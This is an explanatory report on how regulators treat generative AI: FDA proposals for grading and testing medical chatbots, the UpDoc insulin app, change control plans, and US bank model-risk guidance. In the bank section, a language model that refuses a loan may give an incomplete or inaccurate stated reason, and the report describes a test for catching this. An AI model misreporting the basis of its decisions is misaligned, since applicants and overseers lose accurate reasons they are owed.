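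The grid separates these cases better than a rule based on autonomy alone, but it doesn't rank all of them. The insulin adviser is less autonomous than the strep prescriber but can do more harm. The grid doesn't determine which of the two should need more evidence, because it has no rule for weighing one axis against the other. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA also does not set out how much evidence each region of the grid would require, or how the regions correspond to the existing Classes I, II and III.

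*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the axes to the two factors in ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risk: the probability of harm and its severity. On this reading, more autonomy makes harm more probable because fewer people can stop an error. The size of the effect depends on how many errors those people would catch. Suppose a system proposes a wrong dose in 2 cases out of 100. If supervising clinicians catch three-quarters of the errors, 0.5 wrong doses per 100 cases reach patients, and removing the clinicians quadruples the risk. If they catch only a tenth, 1.8 per 100 reach patients, so supervision makes little difference, but the supervised system still has a better place on the grid.

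### Why a disclaimer does not move a product

In the FDA's view, adding "talk to your doctor" to every answer may not make a product's output less directive, so it may not move the product down the activity axis. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that the agency treats directiveness as a continuum. An output becomes more directive as it becomes more specific, more personal or more focused on action, even if it avoids words like "should" and "recommend".

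This seems right. If a chatbot tells a man at two in the morning that his chest pain is probably a pulled muscle and that he should talk to his doctor, he has no doctor to talk to at that hour. The disclaimer doesn't remove the reason the chatbot gave him to go back to bed.

For the same reason, the FDA is considering whether to judge a chatbot on whole, realistic conversations. A patient may start by asking what basal insulin is and, ten messages later, get a dose recommendation. Only the first answer would fit the company's description of the product as educational.

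The user also matters, because patients may be less able than clinicians to recognise a wrong answer, and generalists less able than specialists. For some measurements, such as a value estimated from a blood sample, the device provides non-directive information, but no user can independently tell whether the number is correct. Arnold & Porter note that this concern resembles the decision support exemption, which also depends on whether the user can evaluate the advice, though the two tests do not match exactly and the discussion paper does not change the exemption.

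*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) supports the two axes and agrees with the FDA about disclaimers. It objects that the FDA explains what is not enough to make an output non-directive, but not what is enough, so two companies could classify similar products differently. It sensibly asks for objective criteria with worked examples, and for requirements that rise gradually, because a sharp boundary would tempt companies to design around it.

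The Chamber also argues that a function is not riskier just because a patient uses it. It contrasts a tool that collects information for a patient's next appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. These tools differ in how directive they are, so the comparison does not answer the FDA's concern that the same recommendation may be more dangerous when given to someone who can't judge it.

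### The competence test: ten elements

Sorting products by risk shows how much evidence a company needs. The FDA's proposal for gathering that evidence borrows from medical training. Examiners cannot test a doctor on every patient the doctor will meet, so medical schools and boards test a sample of knowledge and skills, then supervisors watch the doctor at work. For devices with open-ended inputs, the FDA is considering a similar approach that starts with benchmarking, which means running the device through large sets of test cases without patients.

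The company would test the finished product, including its instructions, filters and user interface. A high score for the foundation model would not be enough. Innolitics lists ten elements, and a company would choose among them based on the device's intended use and risk.

| Group | Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising danger | Prompt escalation; no false reassurance or needless alarm |
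| Safety | Staying within scope | Resistance to manipulation and gradual drift, without refusing proper questions |
| Safety | Calibration and deferral | No false confidence on disputed or outdated information |
| Proficiency | Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, special populations |
| Proficiency | Gathering information | Useful follow-up questions; no premature diagnosis |
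| Proficiency | Quantities | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
| Proficiency | Communication | Plain and considerate language that does not encourage automation bias |
| Generalisability | Robustness | Consistent results across repeated runs, rewording and long conversations |
| Generalisability | Subgroups | Performance across demographics, dialects, accents and literacy levels |
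| Agentic | Agentic competence | Safe planning, recognition of tool errors, human checkpoints before irreversible steps |

The agentic element would apply only to devices that plan and carry out several steps. A tester could have a laboratory system return a blood sugar reading of 10 without its unit, which would be somewhat high in millimoles per litre but low enough to kill in milligrams per decilitre. An agent that guesses the wrong unit could order the opposite of the right treatment, so it should stop and ask. Testing only the agent's final recommendation on clean data would miss this kind of failure.

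A device can also fail by escalating too few cases or too many. One that sends every patient to the emergency department will never miss a heart attack, but it wastes money, frightens people and fills beds. Hall Render adds that patients who receive too many false alarms may stop trusting the device.

The company would fix its methods, scoring rules and pass marks beforehand. Public test sets are risky for this purpose because their questions may already be in a model's training data or may be unlike what real patients ask. Also, once every model scores near the maximum, the test can't separate a good device from a mediocre one.

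Someone then has to grade thousands of free-text answers. The FDA wants the graders to be independent of both the device company and the developer of the foundation model, and it would hold a language model used as a grader to the same condition. Innolitics takes this to mean that a language model can do the grading if it is also qualified and people have checked a sample of its work.

Even an accurate automated grader can overstate a device's error rate when errors are rare. If a device gives 20 harmful answers in 1,000, and the grader is right 95 percent of the time about both harmful and harmless answers, it will flag 19 of the 20 harmful answers but also 49 of the 980 harmless ones. Those 68 flags suggest an error rate of 6.8 percent when the true rate is 2 percent, and nearly three-quarters of them are false alarms. Statisticians can correct the total if they know the grader's error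 rates, but people must grade a good number of answers to measure those rates.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to the word "competency" because it suggests a general, human-like ability, and would prefer tests of specific tasks. Part of this disagreement is about wording, since companies would choose the elements to fit the intended use. But the comparison with doctors also assumes that correct answers predict later ones as well for a model as for a doctor. A doctor who answers ten questions about heart failure correctly can probably answer the eleventh, because the same understanding lies behind all of them. A language model's mistakes may be less predictable, so a sample of good answers is weaker evidence about the next one. The robustness tests, which repeat and reword questions, would show how much weaker that evidence is.

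Lenz objects that the FDA does not discuss how a company should write design requirements for a product whose outputs vary, even though a pass mark should come from a design requirement. She also thinks benchmarking and clinical confirmation are mostly new names for verification and validation, which device makers already do.

### Five kinds of clinical confirmation

Benchmarks can't fully predict how a device will work in a busy clinic, so the FDA would add clinical confirmation. It describes five approaches, ordered roughly by rigour and patient exposure.

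A company can begin with retrospective evaluation, in which it runs the device on the records of past patients. This costs little and exposes nobody to harm. It suits a program that drafts X-ray reports, which can work from stored images, better than a chatbot that questions patients, which will soon ask something the records don't answer.

In shadow deployment, the device runs during live care with its outputs hidden from clinicians. This tests the device on current patients and real data feeds, but it can't show whether clinicians would have followed a bad recommendation.

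Standardised patients are trained actors who play a case, as in medical school examinations. They can answer the chatbot's follow-up questions, and the company can repeat the same case with different accents or wording. Clinicians can also judge real cases, with or without knowing which judgements came from the device. A prospective study follows patients whose care involves the device, and researchers may assign patients to it at random. The FDA would not require a prospective study in every case.

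The company also has to choose what to compare the device with. When there is no single correct answer, the FDA suggests a panel of qualified clinicians or the median clinician in practice. According to the law firm WSGR, the agency also notes that it may be right to test the clinician and the device together, and asks whether the device should sometimes be compared with the care a patient would get without it, which may be a long wait for a specialist or no care at all.

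That last choice could decide whether many devices are authorised. A skin-disease chatbot that is worse than a dermatologist might still help people who would otherwise wait six months for an appointment. But it could harm people who have a dermatologist nearby and use the chatbot instead because it is quicker. A company that wins authorisation on the easier comparison would therefore need a way to limit the product to the patients for whom that comparison holds.

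### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after

The FDA is asking whether it should accept greater uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if the company monitors the device more closely afterwards. WSGR describes three kinds of monitoring. The company could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after events such as a change of model. Independent clinicians could review samples of real inputs and outputs. The company could also watch for drift in the patients, the data or the model. The FDA also asks whether supervisory AI agents could do some of this work, and how to evaluate them.

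Innolitics argues enthusiastically for the trade. The firm has a commercial interest, and its author urged the same idea on the FDA at the 2024 committee meeting. He argues that a study before sale tests one version of a model on one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything. Monitoring, he says, covers the versions in use and the patients they are used on, and catches failures nobody could have predicted.

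The obvious drawback is that some failures reach patients before monitoring detects them. How many depends on how quickly monitoring works, and with sampling it can be slow. Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 conversations a week, and an update doubles the share with harmful advice from 1 to 2 percent. Clinicians review 200 conversations a week and raise an alarm if they find at least 16 harmful ones in five weeks. At the old rate they would expect to find 10, and would raise a false alarm just under 5 percent of the time. At the new rate they would expect 20, and would detect the change about 85 percent of the time. Over those five weeks, the update would add harmful advice to about 500 of the chatbot's 50,000 conversations.

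Repeating the benchmarks would reveal a new fault faster, if the test cases cover it. The company could run them overnight without patients, and Innolitics has proposed doing so every night in case a vendor changes its model without notice. But a fixed set of cases will not expose a problem with a new kind of patient. Monitoring is therefore a better substitute for early evidence where errors are mild and reversible, as with advice on poison ivy, than where a single error can kill. The FDA's consequence axis could mark that limit.

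The agency also may not go through with it. Lenz points out that earlier FDA guidance allowed evidence gathered after sale to fill gaps in some applications, but says that in her experience the device centre has been reluctant to accept this. She adds that the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers, whereas the ideas for testing before sale seem to fit within existing processes.

In comments on an earlier FDA request in 2025, the industry group AdvaMed opposed universal monitoring requirements for AI devices and warned of "duplicative or prescriptive new requirements", MedTech Dive reported. Companies would have little reason to support more monitoring unless the FDA eased its requirements before sale in exchange. Hospitals see more need for monitoring. The American Hospital Association called for risk-based monitoring after deployment because some risks of adaptive systems may emerge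 only then, according to 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA Adopt Risk-Based Oversight AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

Monitoring also has to cover changes that the device company did not make. The FDA is considering several levels of control over changes, from a note in the company's own quality records to authorisation in advance. A predetermined change control plan may help little here, because a company may be unable to describe a vendor's next foundation model before it exists.

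To get more information from those vendors, the FDA suggests a voluntary master file. The developer of a foundation model would send the agency confidential details, such as the origin of the model's training data, its known failures and commitments to announce updates. Device companies could then refer to the file in their applications with the developer's permission. This would help the FDA's reviewers more than the device company, which still might not see the contents and would remain responsible for its product's safety. The FDA concedes that developers have little incentive to take part.

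### The comments and what may follow

Comments closed on 19 October 2026. More than 500 arrived, and their advice differed widely, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. On 3 November, Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the comments came from patients, providers and device companies.

Who should be responsible for errors is disputed. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reported that provider groups want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices because, they argue, the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The FDA had asked how to divide monitoring among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and others. If doctors succeed in refusing to act as the safety check, a device that acts "under a clinician's supervision" would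 need stronger evidence of its own safety than its place on the activity axis suggests.

The FDA plans to develop a policy, but it may take a long time. Covington notes that the agency published a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but did not issue the main guidance documents until years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy through individual decisions, authorising the first devices with change control plans as early as 2020. Its decisions on the first generative devices may likewise set the standard before it issues any guidance.

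### The European position

EU device law has no separate category for generative or adaptive devices. Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation classifies software mainly by the harm that a decision based on it could cause. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa. It rises to class IIb if the decision could lead to surgery or a serious decline in health, and to class III, the highest, if it could lead to death or irreversible decline. Advice on chest pain could therefore face the strictest assessment even if a doctor reads it first. The regulation has no counterpart to the US exemption for advice whose basis a clinician can review.

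These rules allow adaptive devices, but makers have to define the learning in advance. The EU AI Act will let a high-risk system continue to learn after sale without a new assessment if the maker determined the changes at the initial assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation.

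## Medical devices: fixed dosing rules, chat interfaces and pre-approved updates

While the FDA considers how to grade generative AI, device makers already have two ways to use a model that can change. They can limit the model to conversation and let fixed software make the critical decision. They can also ask the FDA to approve certain future updates in advance. UpDoc, an insulin app that the FDA cleared on 23 December 2025, uses both.

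### How UpDoc divides the work

UpDoc helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin between appointments. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, it has a web portal for clinicians, a phone app for patients and a cloud application. The cloud application contains a Conversation Service, which handles dialogue with the patient, and a separate Clinical Service.

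The clinician first enters a treatment plan, including the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar target and the rule for adjusting the dose. A doctor might start a patient on 20 units a day, with a target of 80 to 130 milligrams per decilitre, and add 2 units whenever three morning readings average more than 130. The patient tells the app "one forty-two", "one fifty" and "one forty-six" on three mornings, and the conversation software turns these words into numbers. The average is 146, so the dosing software raises the dose to 22 units, as it would every time it received those numbers. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* describes the same division, in which a language model handles the conversation and a locked, deterministic algorithm sets the dose.

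The company's summary, which accompanies the clearance letter from the FDA (2025), lists further limits. One adjustment can change the dose by no more than 20 percent unless the clinician sets a different limit. The software can raise the dose only once every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin. It can lower the dose daily, but repeated decreases trigger a review by the clinician. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

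### What the FDA reviewed

The FDA cleared UpDoc through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The company compared UpDoc with d-Nav, an older insulin calculator into which patients type their readings. It filed software tests, a risk analysis, cybersecurity tests, and usability studies with patients and clinicians, but no clinical study. According to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), the product originated in a randomised trial at Stanford of voice-based AI for managing insulin, but the FDA's summary lists no clinical evidence.

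On 25 June 2026 UpDoc (2026) announced that the FDA had cleared the first medical software to use patient-facing large language models. Innolitics cautioned that the announcement might concern a newer clearance, but McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* connects it to the December letter. The FDA's decision summary does not mention a language model and classifies UpDoc as a drug dose calculator, under a regulation originally meant for lung-function calculators.

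The health department's later statement that the FDA had authorised no generative device may depend on how the FDA defines one. In 2024 the agency defined a generative AI device as one in which the generative model is integral to its output or functionality. UpDoc can calculate a dose from typed readings without any conversation, so the FDA may not regard the model as integral. The FDA also said in 2024 that a generative device would probably raise different safety questions from a non-generative one, which would normally rule out the 510(k) route. UpDoc took that route by comparison with a non-generative device, which suggests that the reviewers treated the chat as another way to enter data.

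The clearance is therefore a precedent for adding a chat interface to a dose calculator, but it doesn't show what evidence the FDA would want for a model that chose the dose. Steptoe expects later applicants to give the model a slightly larger role in the decision with each new product.

### What can still go wrong

A correct formula produces a wrong dose if it receives a wrong number. Innolitics points out that the main risk in a design like UpDoc's is the model extracting the wrong facts from the conversation, rather than inventing a dose.

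Suppose the patient, now on 22 units, has readings of 125, 128 and 115. They average 123, so the dose should stay the same. If the software records "one fifteen" as 150, the average becomes 134 and the dose rises to 24 units. One such mistake may do little harm, but software that regularly confuses "fifteen" with "fifty" in a patient's accent could repeat it. Four 20 percent increases would more than double the dose (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). If the plan allowed an increase every three days, the fourth would come nine days after the first, unless the dose reached the clinician's maximum sooner.

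A low reading is more dangerous to get wrong. If the patient says "sixty-five" and the software records 165, the app won't tell her to eat something sweet, and the false reading may raise her dose. The 20 percent limit offers little protection here, because she needed sugar and perhaps a lower dose.

The symptom lock also depends on what the software records from the conversation. A patient describing breakfast might mention that she felt shaky and sweaty, which are common signs of low blood sugar. If the software records the meal but not the symptoms, the lock will not trigger.

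| Error | Check that could catch it | Described in the public summaries? |
|---|---|---|
| 115 recorded as 1,150 | Reject impossible values | No |
| 115 recorded as 150, or 65 as 165 | Take the reading directly from the meter | Yes, as an option |
| 115 recorded as 150, or 65 as 165 | Ask the patient to confirm the number | No |
| Shakiness not recorded | Ask about symptoms before every dose change | No |
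| Right dose calculated, wrong dose spoken | Display the number straight from the dosing software | No |
| Repeated wrong increases | Maximum dose set by the clinician | Yes |

The full application may well describe more checks. Innolitics thinks the product probably confirms facts with the patient and checks their format before calculating. A direct link to the meter is the best protection against misheard readings because the patient doesn't have to say them aloud. Confirmation is weaker, since a patient who has said "yes" to 50 correct numbers may say it to the next one without listening.

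People also make mistakes when they type, so speech should be judged by whether it causes more errors than a keypad. The FDA's summary gives no error rate for either, and a usability study could easily miss the difference. If the software recorded 1 reading in 500 wrongly, a study in which 30 patients each gave 10 readings would have about a 55 percent chance of finding no errors. With 10,000 patients each reporting one reading a day, the same software would record about 20 wrong readings daily.

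Separating the dose calculation also doesn't control what else the model tells patients. A patient who is vomiting may ask whether to skip her insulin. If the model answers freely, she gets treatment advice that never passed through the dosing software. The company has to restrict such answers, for instance with a fixed reply that sends her to her clinician.

### How a change control plan works

With an authorised predetermined change control plan, a US device maker can make the changes listed in the plan without a new submission, even if they could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts:

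- The description of modifications lists each planned change and its expected effect on the device's performance.
- The modification protocol explains how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it against fixed pass marks, release the update and inform users.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the company will reduce the risks.

For example, a company might sell software that detects wrist fractures on X-rays from two makes of scanner, and plan to retrain it for a third. The company's protocol could require the retrained model to detect at least 92 percent of fractures in a test on 500 images from hospitals that supplied no training data. If the model detects 94 percent and meets the protocol's other requirements, the company documents the result, updates the labelling and releases the new version.

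If the model detects only 90 percent, the company can't release it under the plan or lower the pass mark to 89. It could improve the model and retest it as the protocol allows, but releasing the weaker version would probably require a new submission. Changing the plan generally requires one too. If the company wants the software to detect ankle fractures as well, which the plan doesn't list, it must assess that change under the ordinary rules. A plan must also keep the device within its original intended use.

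The August 2025 guidance includes a flowchart for these decisions and six worked scenarios (Ballard Spahr, 2025). If a company departs from its plan, the FDA says the device would generally be adulterated and misbranded under US law. The agency can seek to seize such products or obtain a court order against the company.

Few companies had used change control plans by 2025. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found most makers of AI devices did not use the plans and called this a "missed opportunity". The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists final guidance on change control plans for medical devices in general.

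### What UpDoc may change

The FDA's summary of UpDoc announces six categories of permitted change but lists only five, and the company's summary also gives five.

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Default values and clinical definitions | Number of readings in an average; highest dose a clinician can set |
| Insulin products | Newly approved insulins; updated dose ranges |
| Dosing features | Carbohydrate counting; doses that depend on the current reading |
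| Interface | Spanish or Mandarin; a new layout |
| Data input | A new glucose monitor; voice commands |

Every change must keep the dosing logic deterministic and leave the core clinical decisions unchanged. The updated software must pass all its automated tests and convert units without error. Imported readings must match typed readings exactly. Clinical experts also review the changes, and the company tells users about them.

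Deterministic dosing makes these tests more informative, but it doesn't guarantee that the formula is correct. If a programmer enters the wrong carbohydrate-to-insulin ratio, the tests will catch it only if someone worked out the expected answers correctly, so clinical review matters as much as the dosing rule.

A change to the interface could also affect the dose. The plan covers Spanish for instructions and the app's screens. If the company also let patients speak Spanish, the software would have to distinguish *sesenta* (60) from *setenta* (70). The difference matters because clinicians commonly treat readings below 70 as low. Tests of the dosing formula would not reveal a problem with those two words, so the company would need recordings of Spanish speakers and a pass mark for recognising the numbers they say.

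### Why scheduled updates work better than continuous learning

The FDA's guidance also covers automatic updates, in which software changes the model without a person approving each change. The agency says it will consider plans for such updates and suggests that companies limit how far the model can change. But as of November 2024 it had "yet to authorize any unlocked AI-enabled device", meaning one that keeps learning in use. Healthcare Dive reported the next month that all AI devices on the market were locked. The FDA may have authorised an unlocked device since, but according to Arnold & Porter, it was still asking in August 2026 how to control devices whose models keep changing.

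A change control plan works best when the company can test each finished version before patients use it. The company with the fracture software would have four versions a year to test if it updated every three months. If the software instead learned from every X-ray, a hospital that took 100 a day could produce 100 versions a day. The company could automate the tests, but it would need reliable answers for new images, and doctors' corrections are sometimes wrong. If it reused the same test images and kept whichever changes raised the score, the model would gradually adapt to those images rather than to patients.

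The guidance allows a plan to include local adaptations, but software that learned separately in 300 hospitals would become 300 different models. A good result in Boston would be weak evidence that the version in Phoenix worked well, and after an injury the company would have to work out which version the hospital was using that day.

A company can avoid most of these problems by letting a copy of the model learn in the background while patients use the fixed version. Every three months, the company freezes the copy, tests it on new images and releases it if it passes. Patients wait longer for improvements, but they only use tested versions.

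### When a vendor changes the model

This schedule works only if the company controls the model. UpDoc's FDA documents do not name a foundation model, but Innolitics cites 2024 reports that UpDoc's technology used OpenAI's GPT-4 and models from Google. A new model from either vendor would leave UpDoc's dosing formula unchanged but could alter how the software interprets what patients say. The new model might record "I was a bit wobbly this morning" as a symptom less often than the old one did, without triggering an error message.

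The FDA's guidance on off-the-shelf software makes the device maker responsible for such changes, even though the maker gives up control of the software's life cycle. Lenz points out that under US quality rules, a design change triggers new testing after release, but a generative device's performance may drift without any distinct change. A company can assess a vendor's update only if it knows about it, as is also true under Europe's draft rules for drug factories.

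The FDA has asked what contracts and technical controls could help, according to Covington. Innolitics advises companies to negotiate for advance notice of changes and for version pinning, where the vendor keeps running one specified version for the company. Pinning gives the company time to test a replacement, but vendors eventually retire old versions. If the vendor gives 30 days' notice and testing takes 60, the company must either use an untested model or switch off the feature. UpDoc could switch it off fairly easily because patients can type their readings instead, but a product that consists entirely of conversation has no such fallback.

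The company could test a replacement model on stored conversations for which people have already recorded the correct readings and symptoms. It would need about 3,000 representative conversations without a mistake to show, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than 1 in 1,000 go wrong. It should also test difficult cases separately, such as "fifteen" and "fifty" in different accents, because a low average error rate could hide a high one for some patients. Nightly retests would detect an unannounced change only after patients had started using the new model.

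The separation in UpDoc's design could also make it easier to approve a new model in advance. The conversation software has to extract only a few facts, so a company could write a plan allowing any replacement model that extracts them at least as accurately and stays within the same limits on advice. It could define those tests without knowing how the next model works. A general medical chatbot would need much broader tests. UpDoc's own plan doesn't list replacing a language model, so under the ordinary rules the company would have to decide whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and file a new 510(k) if it could.

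In an interview with MedTech Dive, Morrison Foerster lawyer Brigid Bondoc compared the FDA's proposed master files for foundation models to the files the agency uses for drugs. Those files let the maker of a gel capsule disclose its ingredients to the FDA without revealing them to the drug company that buys the capsules. A foundation model's file could cover its architecture, its safeguards and its test results for different groups of patients, according to Innolitics. A vendor's promise in the file to announce updates would help a device maker only if the vendor also sent the notices to its customers. A file would not authorise the model for any medical use, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026).

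## Banks: why model risk guidance leaves generative AI out

A US bank can generally start using a new lending model without regulatory approval, whereas a device maker needs the FDA's permission to sell a new product. Examiners later judge how well the bank manages its models. From 2011 they used guidance on model risk management, which the federal banking agencies replaced on 17 April 2026. The new guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents. Europe's draft rule for drug factories also excludes generative AI, but that exclusion would bar the technology from critical uses, while the bank agencies only declined to give advice on it.

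### How a bank manages a credit model

The *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines model risk as the potential for financial harm from decisions based on a model's output. The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued it jointly. Lawyers and bankers usually call it SR 26-2, after the Federal Reserve's letter number.

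Suppose a bank makes personal loans of $10,000 each. A statistical model uses each applicant's income, debts and payment history to estimate their chance of defaulting within a year, and the bank refuses anyone whose estimated chance is above 10 percent.

The bank enters the model in its inventory, a record of the models it is developing or using. A useful entry lists the person responsible, the intended use and the known limitations. If the car loan department later wants to use the model, the entry shows that nobody has tested it on car loans.

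The bank then rates the model's importance, which the agencies call materiality. Materiality depends on exposure, such as the size of the loan portfolio, and on what the model is used for. A model that helps the bank manage its financial risks or meet a regulatory requirement ranks above one that predicts queues at branches. The bank separately assesses the model's inherent risk, based on its complexity, assumptions and data quality. A simple model can therefore need close attention if the bank uses it to decide on $100 million of loans.

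Next, a reviewer checks the model's conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design makes sense. The reviewer might notice that the developers trained the model only on people the bank had lent money to. Nobody knows whether rejected applicants would have repaid their loans, so the model's estimates for similar people are partly guesswork.

The bank also compares the model's estimates with what happened, which the agencies call outcomes analysis. A comparison of totals can hide serious errors:

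| Borrowers | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 8,000 | 160 (2%) | 120 (1.5%) |
| Self-employed | 2,000 | 140 (7%) | 180 (9%) |
| Total | 10,000 | 300 | 300 |

The model predicts the total number of defaults exactly, but overestimates the risk for employees and underestimates it for the self-employed. Chance is an unlikely explanation. If defaults were independent, the number among the self-employed would have a standard deviation of about 11 (the square root of 2,000 × 0.07 × 0.93), and the actual number is 40 above the prediction. Defaults are not fully independent, because a downturn affects many borrowers at once, so the bank would also check whether the economy had changed.

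The error becomes expensive if the mix of borrowers shifts. With 5,000 loans to each group, the model would predict 450 defaults, but 525 borrowers would default at the rates the bank has observed. Ongoing monitoring should reveal such a shift. The bank could then add two percentage points to every self-employed applicant's estimate as a temporary correction, known as an overlay, while its developers rebuild the model.

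Throughout this process, the agencies look for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts who know enough to find a fault and have enough standing to get it corrected. A reviewer whose pay depends on the volume of new loans may find the problem with self-employed borrowers and not report it.

A bank would normally finish validating a model before using it. If the bank urgently needs the model, the agencies accept earlier use with compensating controls, such as a limit on the decisions the bank uses it for.

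Some of this guidance applies easily to generative AI. A bank that asks a language model to read loan applications and write a recommendation on each can put the model in its inventory and rate its importance. Outcomes analysis is harder because the bank has to wait a year to compare the recommendations with defaults, and by then the vendor may have replaced the model. Experts have to grade the written reasoning because there is no later outcome to compare it with. Conceptual review is harder still if the vendor won't disclose how it trained the model, although the agencies accept benchmarking against other models when reviewing the theory is impractical.

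### What changed between 2011 and 2026

The Federal Reserve and the OCC wrote the earlier guidance, known as SR 11-7, in April 2011, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017. Banks organised whole departments around its three main subjects, which were development and use, validation, and governance. It also called for a review of each model at least once a year. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agency had begun to relax this by 2025, when it clarified that community banks need not validate their models annually.

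The 2026 text defines a model more narrowly. The 2011 guidance defined it as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The new definition requires the method to be "complex" and drops mathematical theories from the list. The agencies exclude simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A rule that refuses every applicant whose debt payments exceed 45 percent of income would probably not count as a model, though the default model would.

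The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A smaller bank may still find it relevant if it relies heavily on complex models or does business outside traditional community banking.

The agencies also state that a bank's failure to follow the guidance will not result in supervisory criticism, meaning a formal finding by examiners that the bank must fix something. This is less of a change than it seems, because the agencies confirmed in 2021 rules that guidance does not have the force of law. In a footnote, they keep their power to act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of model risk. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* likewise says that departing from the guidance does not by itself justify criticism, but an unsafe practice does.

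Under the 2026 text, an examiner can't criticise the bank merely for skipping outcomes analysis, which means comparing the default model's predictions with actual results. If the bank keeps lending on bad estimates until the losses threaten its capital, the examiner can object to the unsafe lending. The examiner's case is clearest after the bank has already lost money.

The OCC withdrew several older documents on the same day, including a 1997 bulletin on how to examine credit scoring models and the model risk booklet in its examiners' handbook. The joint statement on models that detect money laundering was also withdrawn. Examiners therefore have less detailed written material than they had in March 2026, even for ordinary credit models.

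### An exclusion that forbids nothing

A footnote to the definition of a model excludes generative and agentic AI. The agencies call them "novel and rapidly evolving" and give no other reason. The guidance still covers other AI, such as a machine-learning system that detects card fraud. The draft for drug factories would keep adaptive models out of important uses, but the banking guidance does not. The agencies say only that the timing and frequency of validation depend partly on how often and how much a model changes.

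Under the footnote, a bank's own risk management and governance practices should determine suitable controls for tools outside the guidance. The footnote does not ban generative AI or limit it to an advisory role. A bank that let a language model approve and refuse loans with no human involved would not be departing from SR 26-2, because the guidance does not cover that model, but the footnote does not approve the arrangement either.

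Some language models would have fallen outside the guidance even without the footnote, because a written credit recommendation is not a quantitative estimate. The footnote matters more when a language model produces a number. A language model that reads an applicant's bank statements and returns a 4 percent chance of default does much the same job as the statistical model, but the guidance covers only the statistical model.

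A single loan decision may also involve both kinds of model. A language model might read an applicant's payslip and pass her monthly income to the default model. If it reads $4,100 as $1,400, the default model will overestimate her risk, however well the bank validated it on correct figures. The guidance covers the default model, and the agencies list input quality among the things that affect its risk. A careful bank would therefore test the two models together on real payslips, but a bank that followed the scope of the guidance literally might test only the default model. UpDoc, the insulin app, has the same weakness where its conversation software passes readings to its dosing formula.

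The guidance also advises banks to assess risk in aggregate, because several models may rely on the same data or assumptions and fail together. This advice would be useful for generative AI. If a bank's lending, complaints and fraud teams all use one vendor's foundation model, a faulty update could affect all three at once.

### What still binds a bank

General banking law applies whatever technology a bank uses. The agencies can issue orders against a bank that operates in an unsafe or unsound way, or fine it, and blaming the model is not a defence.

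A bank that buys a model from a vendor stays responsible for what the model does. The agencies' nonbinding 2023 guidance on third-party relationships covers planning, due diligence, contracts, monitoring and termination. For a hosted language model, the contract would need to specify what the vendor may do with customers' payslips, how it will announce a new version, and how the bank will keep operating if the service fails. SR 26-2 calls for banks to validate and monitor vendors' models even when they cannot see the code or the training data. It does not apply to a vendor's language model, but a bank would have trouble defending a lower standard for a less predictable product.

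Fair lending law is the most specific constraint on lending decisions. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex or age. Its implementing regulation requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons must describe the factors the lender actually considered, and telling her only that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough.

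A points-based scorecard makes this easy. If an applicant loses 40 points for high debts, 25 for a short credit history and 5 for recent applications elsewhere, the bank can tell her about the debts and the short history.

A language model that reads her whole file produces no such tally. It might refuse her and, when the bank asks why, answer that her debts are too high. The file may also contain a letter explaining an eight-month gap in employment. The bank could check the stated reason by deleting the gap and rerunning the model with everything else unchanged. If the model now approves her, the gap affected the decision and the stated reason was at best incomplete.

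This kind of check quickly becomes laborious. A file with 20 relevant facts needs 20 runs to test each fact alone and another 190 to test every pair, and the bank must repeat each run several times if the outputs vary. It is simpler to have the language model collect and organise the documents and use a scorecard to make the decision, because the bank can read the reasons directly from the scorecard. SR 26-2 does not require banks to divide the work this way, but doing so makes it easier to meet the duty to give accurate reasons. European banks will have further duties from December 2027, when the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements start to apply to credit assessments of individuals.

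### What banks use it for, and what examiners ask

The OCC has encouraged banks to adopt AI. In a December 2025 report, it warned that a lack of investment in new technology "may present material risks to long-term bank performance", according to regreport.info's *OCC system risk report emphasizes innovation; economic, cyber risks eyed* (2025). The OCC's *Semiannual Risk Perspective Spring 2026* (2026) presents generative AI and AI agents as ways to automate and improve core operations and customer service.

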